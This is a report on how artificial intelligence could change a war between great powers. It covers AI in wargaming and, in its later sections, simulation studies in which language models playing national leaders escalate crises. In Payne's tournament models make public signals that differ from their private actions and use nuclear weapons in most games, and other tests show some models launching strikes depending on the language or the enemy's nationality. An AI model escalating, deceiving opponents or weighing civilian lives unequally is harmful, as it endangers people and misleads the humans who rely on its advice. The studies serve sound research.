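# Artificial intelligence and the conduct of a great-power war

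## What would count as AI changing a great-power war

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan strikes, steer drones and defend computer networks. Some policymakers and analysts expect the technology to transform war between the most powerful states. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, notes that this belief is growing while researchers are only beginning to understand how AI will change the fighting. Because no great powers have fought each other with these systems, the expectation rests on smaller wars, experiments and reasoning. Whether it is correct also depends partly on what "transform" means.

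### Great-power war and its levels

A great-power war is a large war between states with leading armed forces, such as the United States and China, usually with nuclear weapons on both sides. *War and Peace* (Levy, 2002), a survey of research on the causes of war, uses the criterion that at least one great power must fight on each side. A superpower's war against a much weaker state therefore doesn't count, however destructive it becomes.

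The definition does not require a world war. *How Sanguine Can We Be About Great Power War*, in Military Strategy Magazine, points out that much of the research on whether major war has disappeared equates it with the total wars of the twentieth century, although two great powers could also fight for limited aims or through proxies. This difference matters for AI because a three-week war over one island would reward fast decisions and weapons already in stock, while factories and recruits would probably matter more in a war of several years.

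Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level concerns single fights, such as a drone crew finding and destroying a tank. The operational level concerns whole campaigns, such as landing an army on an island and keeping it supplied for six weeks under missile attack. At the strategic level, a government uses force to reach political aims, and must judge whether the island is worth a war and what would make the enemy's leaders settle.

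Skill at one level may not carry over to the next, and research has covered the levels unevenly. The British government commissioned *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) to examine the strategic effects of military AI. The study noted that much earlier work had dealt with tactics or non-military topics, and one of its main findings was "deep uncertainty" about AI's impacts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that most publicly known cyber operations have stayed tactical and that AI could lift some of them to the strategic level by easing the shortage of human experts.

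### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Much of the current debate is about language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to read and produce language, code and plans. An intelligence officer might give one 4,000 intercepted messages and ask which of them mention fuel shortages. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. An agent told to find a way into an enemy port's computers could scan the network, write attack code, test it and try something else if it failed. Older and narrower kinds of AI also matter in war, such as the image recognition that helps a drone stay aimed at a moving vehicle.

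Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive work. A military AGI could, in principle, do the job of an entire general staff, from reading intelligence to designing the campaign and rewriting orders as the fighting develops. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) reduces its expected advantages to two: it could make better decisions, and it would certainly make faster ones.

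METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known measure of existing systems, the time horizon. It measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

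Most of those tasks involve software, and their answers are easy to check. Models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and rewards the successful ones, is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. It works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check each attempt.

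Military work falls on both sides of that divide. A tester can find out in seconds whether attack code opens a computer, but a prediction that sinking one ship will bring an enemy government to the negotiating table can be checked only long afterwards, if at all. The time horizon also needs careful interpretation for military purposes, because a model at its limit fails on about half its attempts. That failure rate is acceptable when a planning staff wants rough options to choose from, but not when it is deciding whether a building holds soldiers or a school.

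### Three tests of change

The claim that AI will change war can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The weakest standard is the task test, which AI passes if it makes some military job faster, cheaper or more accurate. If AI cuts the time a headquarters needs to write a plan from two days to two hours, it passes, whatever happens to the plan afterwards.

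AI passes the campaign test if a campaign ends differently from how it would have ended without AI. A different side might win, or the same side might win after a far longer fight or with far heavier losses. This is much harder to establish because nobody can rerun the campaign without AI. If both armies use AI to plan twice as fast, neither may gain an advantage, but AI could still change the course of the fighting if it helps defenders more than attackers. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions that make good use of advanced AI to become even harder to take.

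AI passes the final test, aims and means, if it leads states to fight for different things or with different instruments. Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent. In Weisiger's account, they rule out direct challenges to the core interests of nuclear-armed states, even if nobody fires one. AI would meet this test if, for example, it led governments to rely on cyber attacks against an enemy's power supply to get concessions that they would once have sent an army to win.

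A calculation with invented numbers shows how AI can pass the task test without changing the campaign. Suppose a force starts a 100-day campaign with 2,000 long-range missiles and receives 5 more each day. Its planners prepare 50 targets a day, with one missile for each. The stock runs out after about 44 days, and from then on the force can strike only 5 targets a day. If AI raises the planners' output to 500 targets a day, the stock runs out after about 4 days. In both cases the force has fired 2,500 missiles by day 100, because the number of strikes was limited by its supply of missiles, not its planning capacity.

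Faster planning with AI could still matter because of timing. If the enemy's aircraft would have scattered to hidden airstrips by day 5, then 2,000 strikes in 4 days might destroy an air force that would have survived a slower attack, and the campaign could well end differently. The value of faster planning therefore depends on factors outside the software, such as how quickly the enemy disperses and repairs, and how many missiles the factories deliver. Weisiger applies the same reasoning to AGI, arguing that firepower between equals is so high that no system would reliably last long on the battlefield, and that the rate of resupply would limit even an army that used AGI well.

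A successful campaign may also fail to achieve the political aim. Weisiger cites Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States did not lack military capacity but still could not impose the form of government it wanted.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence on all this differs in how it came about, and the differences limit what anyone can conclude from it.

| Grade | What it covers | Where the step to a great-power war can fail |
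|---|---|---|
| Observed in war | Events in actual fighting, such as the jamming of drones in Ukraine | The opponents are unequal, the stakes differ, and the warring sides control much of the reporting |
| Tested in experiments | Measured performance on a real task under controlled conditions, such as an AI agent attacking a test network | No enemy responds, or the enemy responds only as the testers allow |
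| Simulated | Results of wargames (structured exercises in which players make decisions in an invented conflict) and of computer models of combat | The designers' assumptions shape the result |
| Argued | Reasoning from theory, history or analogy, including every claim about what AGI would do in a war | No event or measurement has yet checked the conclusion |

Each claim is graded separately because a single work often contains claims of different grades. Weisiger's statement that armies in Ukraine have met drones with jamming and netting is an observation from war, while the conclusion that AGI-driven weapons would provoke similar countermeasures is an argument, though a reasonable one. The grades are not a strict ranking. A careful experiment on how well agents find software flaws may be a better guide to cyber conflict than a government's boast about an attack whose effects nobody else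 has seen.

For a war between great powers, any grade must rest on indirect evidence. Levy counts an average of one such war per decade over the past five centuries, but they became steadily less frequent. There were three in the twentieth century and arguably none after 1945, which by 2002 was already the longest peace between great powers in 500 years. The century's total rises to five if China already ranked as a great power before the Korean War and the short Soviet-Japanese war of 1939 is included. Even then, the most recent case ended in 1953, before satellite reconnaissance and computer networks, and China had no nuclear weapons at the time. No two great powers with nuclear arsenals have fought a large war against each other. Levy also finds that great-power wars grew deadlier as they grew rarer, so the few modern cases are a poor guide to a limited war.

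### The wars in Ukraine and Iran

Two wars, neither of them settled in early December 2026, supply much of the recent evidence from actual fighting.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States and European states have supplied Ukraine with weapons, money and intelligence. On 4 December 2026, Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that Ukraine and these supporters were preparing a common position for peace talks with Russia.

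The war is useful as evidence mainly because two large armies with modern weapons have had more than four years to copy and counter each other's inventions. Scharre (2024), a specialist on military AI, described one example in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* after a visit in 2024. Both sides used drones heavily. Human operators flew most of them over a communications link, and a drone that lost its link was useless, so both sides turned to jamming. This is direct evidence that a technical lead can shrink once the enemy sees how it works.

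The war in Ukraine is an imperfect stand-in for a war between equals. Russia is the only side that is a great power or has nuclear weapons, so the war can show how a nuclear-armed state fights a conventional war but not how two such states would behave towards each other. Ukraine also depends on foreign suppliers who limit what they send. The fighting has been mostly on land, whereas a war between the United States and China would probably depend mainly on ships, aircraft, long-range missiles and satellites.

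The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across the country and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases in the region and at the states that host them, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Its allies, including Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, joined the war, and several Gulf states struck back at Iran. Pakistan's prime minister announced a peace agreement on 14 June, but the ceasefire broke down two weeks later (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). A renewed truce collapsed on 8 July. In early November a senior Iranian official said the two countries were far from a deal (Hafezi 2026, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*). Days later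 President Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

This war, unlike the one in Ukraine, shows the world's strongest armed forces using current AI in combat, including software that helps plan strikes. AI-made fakes have also circulated among audiences on every side. The war is also a recent case of tactical success without a settlement. The opening strikes killed the head of the enemy state, but nine months later the two governments were still negotiating.

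But the sides were very unequal. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no modern air force. It could hit American bases in the Middle East but had little means of striking the United States. China could attack the satellites, communications and distant bases on which American AI systems depend, and would use its own AI. American success with AI against Iran is therefore weak evidence about a war with China. Failure would be stronger evidence, because a system that failed against Iran would be unlikely to work against a stronger enemy.

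## How language models are used in wargames

Armed forces cannot rehearse a war between the United States and China, so their officers play commanders or governments in wargames instead. Language models now help with most of the work involved. According to *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (Turn Zero, 2026), an essay by a wargaming practitioner, it was fairly normal by November 2026 for models to draft scenarios, play the enemy and write the first version of the final report.

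### What militaries want from a game

Teaching wargames give officers practice at making decisions. Designers use analytical wargames to try to answer a question, such as how a crisis over Taiwan might unfold, and may run a game once to explore a new problem or many times to compare the results. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the players' reasoning matters as much as their choices. For example, a game can show which intelligence reports a team ignored or whether working in a group made its members more aggressive.

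Somebody also has to decide the outcome of the players' moves, a task wargamers call adjudication. In the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel of the 1820s, umpires used tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow, as Epstein recounts in *Thumb on the scale* (2026).

Computers have long played games with fixed moves and scoring, such as chess. They were of little use in games where players can propose anything they can put into words and the umpire can respond just as freely. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies, calls such games open-ended. Language models have made it practical to use computers in them.

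### One turn, step by step

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, tried language models in a game called Pacific Strategy. The faculty members who ran it described the game in War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025). In the game's scenario, Taiwan declares independence and China invades. Over three days, students play through a six-month crisis, then two turns of a month each, and finally 72 hours of fighting.

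A turn opens with an intelligence report and orders from a higher headquarters, which set out the scenario. A model can write these documents in minutes, and Panda and Reddie consider this its most immediate use. They also suggest using it to check a scenario for contradictions before the players arrive. The danger is that the model's text can be convincing but wrong. Players at the college kept asking how far an aircraft carrier could travel in 72 hours and how much ammunition was on Guam, and a false answer to either question would distort later moves.

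For its move, each team had an hour to plan its reconnaissance, which determined how many enemy units the faculty revealed. The team then gave a 30-minute briefing, with a written plan of 5 to 10 pages and a map. Students used a language model to draft faster but did most of the work by hand.

A language model can also play the opposing team. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged video of the boarding. The response divided the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. Experts on Russia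 found the model too measured because it never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk. Officers who practised only against it would prepare for a more restrained opponent than the real Russia. Wolfe traces this restraint partly to the model's instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's personal style.

A language model has the most power in a wargame when it adjudicates, because the players must treat the umpire's ruling as what happened. At the War College, the faculty discussed the main results and then gave both teams' plans to the model, which identified where they conflicted and recommended an outcome. The faculty had set no criteria, and the model weighed the plans on their balance of risk and decisiveness, their coordination of different forces and their use of allies. These resembled the college's curriculum,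 so the model might have favored a plan that read like good coursework over one that would work. In large battles, the faculty chose the result and the model only estimated losses, such as about 70% of two Chinese amphibious brigades in a failed southern landing.

Epstein measured how stable language models' rulings are when they act as umpires, using 378 moves from nine games of a non-military exercise. For each move, the model set a target that a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed, so any change in outcome came from the model. Under semi-rigid adjudication, where the model could adjust a number from the rulebook, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed when the same model judged the same moves again. Under free adjudication, where the model set the number alone, 14% to 16% changed.

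Small chances of a changed ruling add up over a game. If each of 20 rulings has an independent 4% chance of changing in a rerun, the chance that at least one changes is about 56%. If each has a 15% chance, it is about 96%. Epstein's players followed a script, but in a live game a changed ruling would also change what people did next. Consistent rulings can also be inaccurate, since a rulebook can be wrong in the same way every time.

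The umpires next describe the new situation. The War College's model wrote a timeline of events and a fresh intelligence summary, while the faculty updated the map. Instructors removed hallucinations, plausible statements that the model had invented. They also changed some outcomes deliberately, for example to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. Long games add another risk. Matlin and colleagues warn that models have difficulty staying consistent over long texts. A model might, for example, treat a port as usable even though missiles destroyed it two turns earlier.

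Players explain their decisions in a debrief after the last turn. A language model can search hundreds of pages of notes for repeated patterns, or for moments when a player's stated reasons did not match the decision. The organisers of a planned US military tournament against an AI-controlled enemy intend to give the human participants a review tool with a language model (Harper, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, 2026). People still have to separate real insights from side effects of the game's design (Turn Zero, *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame*, 2026). If a model made the move under discussion, its explanation may be unreliable, because the reasons a model writes down do not always match what produced its answer.

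### GenWar and the laws of physics

GenWar, a set of tools from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is meant to keep a language model's fabrications out of a wargame's results. It uses AFSIM, US military software that simulates ships, aircraft and weapons in combat. AFSIM runs quickly, but a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up a scenario, as Breaking Defense reported in *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025).

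In GenWar Sim, a player types an order in plain English, such as an order to send two destroyers to block a strait. A language model translates the order into the inputs that AFSIM needs. AFSIM calculates what happens, and the language model reports the result in plain language. Players can get a ruling in about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. Because the system logs every move, they can also go back a turn and try something else.

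This division of labour matters for validity, which is whether a game's results reveal anything true about a real war. When a language model adjudicates alone, a landing may fail only because landings tend to fail in the model's training data. In GenWar, a landing fails because the simulated ships lacked range or too many missiles got through, and an analyst can trace and repeat the calculation. AFSIM also rejects impossible inputs. Andrew Mara of APL gave the example of language-model output in which 16 aircraft have landed on the moon.

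The simulation cannot detect an order that is physically possible but isn't what the player intended. If the player wants the destroyers to stay out of missile range but the model enters a course that takes them into it, AFSIM would calculate their loss correctly, and the player might blame the plan rather than the model's mistake. The results also depend on the figures analysts enter for Chinese missiles and radars, and some of those figures are guesses. Physics also cannot determine whether Taiwan's government would keep fighting after it lost a major port, which is the kind of question strategic games are meant to explore.

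For political questions, APL developed SAGE, a tool in which chatbots can take some or all of the seats at, for example, a meeting of the US National Security Council. APL's James Miller told a conference in August 2025 that when chatbots fill every seat, the game "loves to go off the rails". In Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), Kevin Mather, the head of the GenWar Lab, denied that AI players make optimal decisions and described GenWar's output as "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster. Traditional simulation studies take between three months and a year but are still much more detailed.

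### Trials at NATO and the staff college

In Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment run by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway on 28 November 2025, AI first played every role in a whole wargame by itself. It told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. People then played alongside it and found that it taught the rules well but applied them inaccurately. For a final round, the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI's compliance and rulings both improved significantly, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). The announcement contains no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. By June 2026, NATO had also used AI on a small scale to help organise a major exercise, and its leaders wanted to use it more, as Magnuson reported in *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (2026).

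The US Army Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, measured the speed of a wargame in which a language model judged the results of moves. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers gamed an Indo-Pacific campaign against an enemy of similar strength. They entered each unit's task and position in a spreadsheet. The model, which had access to military doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities, returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, movements and fuel. The officers spent about a minute checking each ruling, corrected it and continued.

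The two groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while teams working by hand finished one or two. In *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal, the instructors and students who ran the trial reported a fivefold gain. Averaged across the two groups, the gain was closer to two to four and a half times. They also counted the nine turns as equivalent to 900, because the model drew hundreds of random results within each turn. But repeated draws only give a more precise estimate of what the probability tables already imply, without adding any new decisions by a thinking opponent.

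The most valuable result came in the sixth turn, when the model found a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed at a staging base. The officers also caught errors by the model. When it underestimated how many missiles a strong opponent would fire at once, they made the enemy deadlier. Earlier versions of the system had favoured the friendly side too much.

A later trial at the same college found that detailed instructions were one source of that bias. The model consistently favoured the officers' side when they described every friendly action in detail, and shorter instructions produced rulings they considered far more realistic. In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies, and the model ruled that the battalion kept 75% of its strength and the enemy 40%. The officers thought this too generous until they read the model's explanation,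 which cited air and artillery support that they had assumed would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the battalion kept 55% of its strength.

In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, the officers concluded that the model's logic was sound. The rerun showed that the model responded to its inputs, and it exposed an unstated assumption. But the officers could not establish that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength without comparing the result with actual battles or an independent simulation.

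### Are models nearly expert players?

Matlin and colleagues argue that language models are quickly closing in on human experts at planning strategy and will eventually overtake them, a much larger claim than these trials support. Their review sorts existing studies by how much freedom players and umpires have, and does not measure models against experts. Its first version listed evaluation as an unsolved problem, because researchers had no standard way to test how well a model performs over a long game with people. According to Army Times, Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at a Washington think tank, thinks most of the common models have not been tested enough in strategy and statecraft. METR's finding that models do much worse on tasks that depend on judgement is another reason to doubt Matlin and colleagues' prediction.

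The claim could still be correct. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than those in the 2025 trials, and Wolfe's game used ChatGPT 4.0, an old model even then. But greater skill would not make their use safe. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame with language models should inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can check. The dangers Matlin lists include opaque adjudication and a failure of strategic imagination.

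### The category error

Panda and Reddie's objection would hold even if models became brilliant strategists. They call it a category error to treat games among models as wargaming, because such games search for the best move and produce data about models, whereas wargames are used to study how people decide under pressure. A flawless strategist might even be a worse substitute for a proud, frightened or badly informed leader, and Wolfe's overly rational Russia is consistent with that concern. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players forget things and hold grudges, and that such flaws help games reflect the decisions people make in real conflicts.

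The objection is sound for games about human choice, but it is weaker for games about physical questions, such as whether a staging base runs out of fuel. The answer depends mainly on consumption and deliveries, and a model that tracks both can be useful even if it does not behave like a person. Panda and Reddie object to models that replace the players, but they welcome models that write scenarios, assist the enemy team or help umpires.

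Human players are also imperfect substitutes for real leaders. When American officers play China's leaders, the game records how American officers decide. Mather says in AFCEA's article that it is hard to show that a model can imitate American experts who are imitating an adversary, and much harder to show that it can imitate the adversary. A model that could imitate the experts would share their mistakes about China, but it would be roughly as valid as the players it replaced and would cost less.

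The charge is weakest where models actually advise leaders. If a president's staff ask a model for options during a crisis, the model's tendencies, including any tendency to escalate, affect the crisis itself. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) therefore recommends giving AI the same roles in wargames that it will have in real decisions. Software has already helped plan American strikes on Iran, so AI advice in a real conflict is no longer a remote possibility, at least below the level of heads of state. Panda and Reddie limit their claim to conflicts that people control, so they disagree with League and Dawson on this point less than it first appears.

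To study such advice, researchers would need to have people play with a model advising them, rather than have two models play each other. They would need to record when the players followed the model's advice and when they should not have. The model and its instructions would also have to be the ones leaders use, because both affect the advice. NATO's mountain warfare centre came close to this format in 2025, when human players consulted a chatbot. The centre's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports that the chatbot helped players explain their decisions more clearly, which does not mean that the decisions were better.

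### From faster games to a different war

AI already improves wargaming as a task, because it lets staffs play more turns in an afternoon. It would change a campaign only if the games revealed something true about the coming war that officers would otherwise have missed, and someone acted on it in time.

Johns Hopkins APL hopes to run hundreds of wargames within days and look for patterns. Running more games reduces the effect of luck, but not of an error that all the games share. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fleet would really stop 40 of 100 incoming missiles, but the simulation assumes that it would stop 60. In a single game, 35 or 45 missiles might get through. A thousand games would average very close to 40, and an admiral would be more confident in that figure even though 60 missiles would really get through.

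A correct finding is useful only if it leads to changes in the forces. Planners who learn of a fuel shortage can move fuel before the fighting starts. If they learn that missiles will run out in the second week, factories will need years to make more, so faster games help only if governments learn of the problem early enough to fund that production. China could also run such games and find its own weaknesses, or the same American ones.

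AI-assisted wargames may have a more direct effect through education. The Army War College wants a game simple enough for 400 students in 24 seminars. Officers who have fought ten campaigns on a map might recognise a failing plan sooner in a real one. An army could test this by training one group with many AI-assisted games and another with few, then having both play without AI against an opponent neither had met. At the staff college's first trial, senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters. But the officers could use the model throughout, so it is unclear how much of the plans' quality came from what they had learned and how much from the model.

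## What language models do when they play leaders in a crisis

Most AI in wargames assists the people who run or play them. Some researchers have instead let language models play the national leaders, to see whether they escalate a crisis. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can end in nuclear war. All of the evidence comes from simulations. In some experiments the models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and in others they almost never did, and sometimes the same model behaved both ways in different experiments.

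### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had a language model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear strikes. All five models in the study escalated. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The researchers found it hard to predict when a model would suddenly escalate.

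In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and had language models simulate the same players. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

The alarming headlines of 2026 came mainly from a tournament that Payne (2026) describes in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.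 The games used seven crisis scenarios, including a test of their alliances and a race for rare minerals.

On each turn, a model chose one of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the escalation ladder of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 escalate from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each option has a numerical value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models received only the verbal descriptions.

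Turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a turn worked. GPT-5.2 was losing territory in a scenario where the enemy was trying to overthrow the government and the game would end after 20 turns.

Each model first read the military balance and a record of what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, and judged how far to trust that opponent. It then forecast the opponent's next move. On turn 18 GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault, and Gemini now expected an all-out conventional war. Finally, each model wrote a public signal and chose a private action, without seeing what the other was choosing. The signal and the action did not have to match. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign of several strikes on military targets, which it described as "controlled".

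The program then revealed both actions. Territory shifted towards the side with the higher-valued action, in proportion to the gap, and both sides lost forces. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. In GPT-5.2's campaign, such an accident raised an action three rungs to strategic nuclear war, which ended the game.

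At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts or forward deployments, in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The tactical figure counts every action valued at 450 or more, including two that are threats, so actual strikes may have been somewhat rarer. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less escalatory action.

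In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions. Models that were losing sometimes fought less hard, but the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. Nuclear pressure seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions.

Who won depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won.

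| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 79% | 7% |

The win counts leave out the games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It accepted gradual losses when there was always another turn but struck when the next loss would be final, often after its earlier restraint had led its opponent to predict further restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's caution as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic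 nuclear attack and won.

This reversal is based on four to eight games per model in each condition. The deadline games also had different stories, including the overthrow of a government and an expected nuclear first strike, so higher stakes could explain part of the change. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the stakes cannot be fully separated. One closer comparison supports the deadline having an effect. In early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced limit, GPT-5.2 de-escalated despite instructions that survival required striking first.

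### Changing the instructions

If a deadline can make a model more aggressive, other wording might make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed. They ran each version ten times with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Their escalation score gives −2 points for a peace move and 60 for a nuclear strike.

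Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation was less effective than this direct instruction and reduced the score by only 8%.

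Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that a user can restrain at least this model with little effort. But some escalation remained in every version, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have received an excellent score.

Even the language in which the instructions are written can affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The country had nuclear weapons and its enemy had none, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran every version 30 times in each of four languages.

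The clearest test was a scenario in which the model's side was far ahead and did not need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its launch rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was losing badly and only a launch could save it, the language made little difference (97% against 90%). Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was ahead, in 13% of runs compared with 53% in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

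To find the cause, Touchent varied the language of the instructions and the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason. With English instructions, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The scenario text was the same in both cases, so a mistranslation cannot explain the difference. The model had launched in only 40% of runs before Touchent ordered it to write out its analysis in English.

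Using Japanese would not be a reliable safeguard, because the same language can affect models differently. Switching to French eliminated Claude Sonnet's unnecessary launches but raised Gemini Pro's rate from 53% to 100%. A safety test in one language may therefore be a poor guide to a model's advice in another, which matters if Washington and Beijing consult similar models in different languages.

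### A broader test with less nuclear use

Benjamin Jensen had complained that common models were not tested enough in statecraft, and he later helped build a much larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. Half concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and how they framed the danger, and they asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

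In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options' combined share of answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

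The answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a gap that may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

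In crisis scenarios, Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, but it refused to cooperate in 69% of its arms-control answers. Scale AI built the benchmark with Jensen's think tank, and its summary, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three models in the tournament. Payne expected this and wrote that some follow-up work was already under way, but no rerun with the models of late 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. The benchmark and the language test used somewhat newer versions of Claude and Gemini, but the same GPT-5.2.

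Fitoussi (2026) informally tested newer models in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asking them whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck China in 10 of 12 trials when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it only weakly. One writer's test of one dilemma is weak evidence of how newer models would handle a long crisis, but it gives no reason to assume that details such as country names no longer affect their choices.

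### Why models escalate

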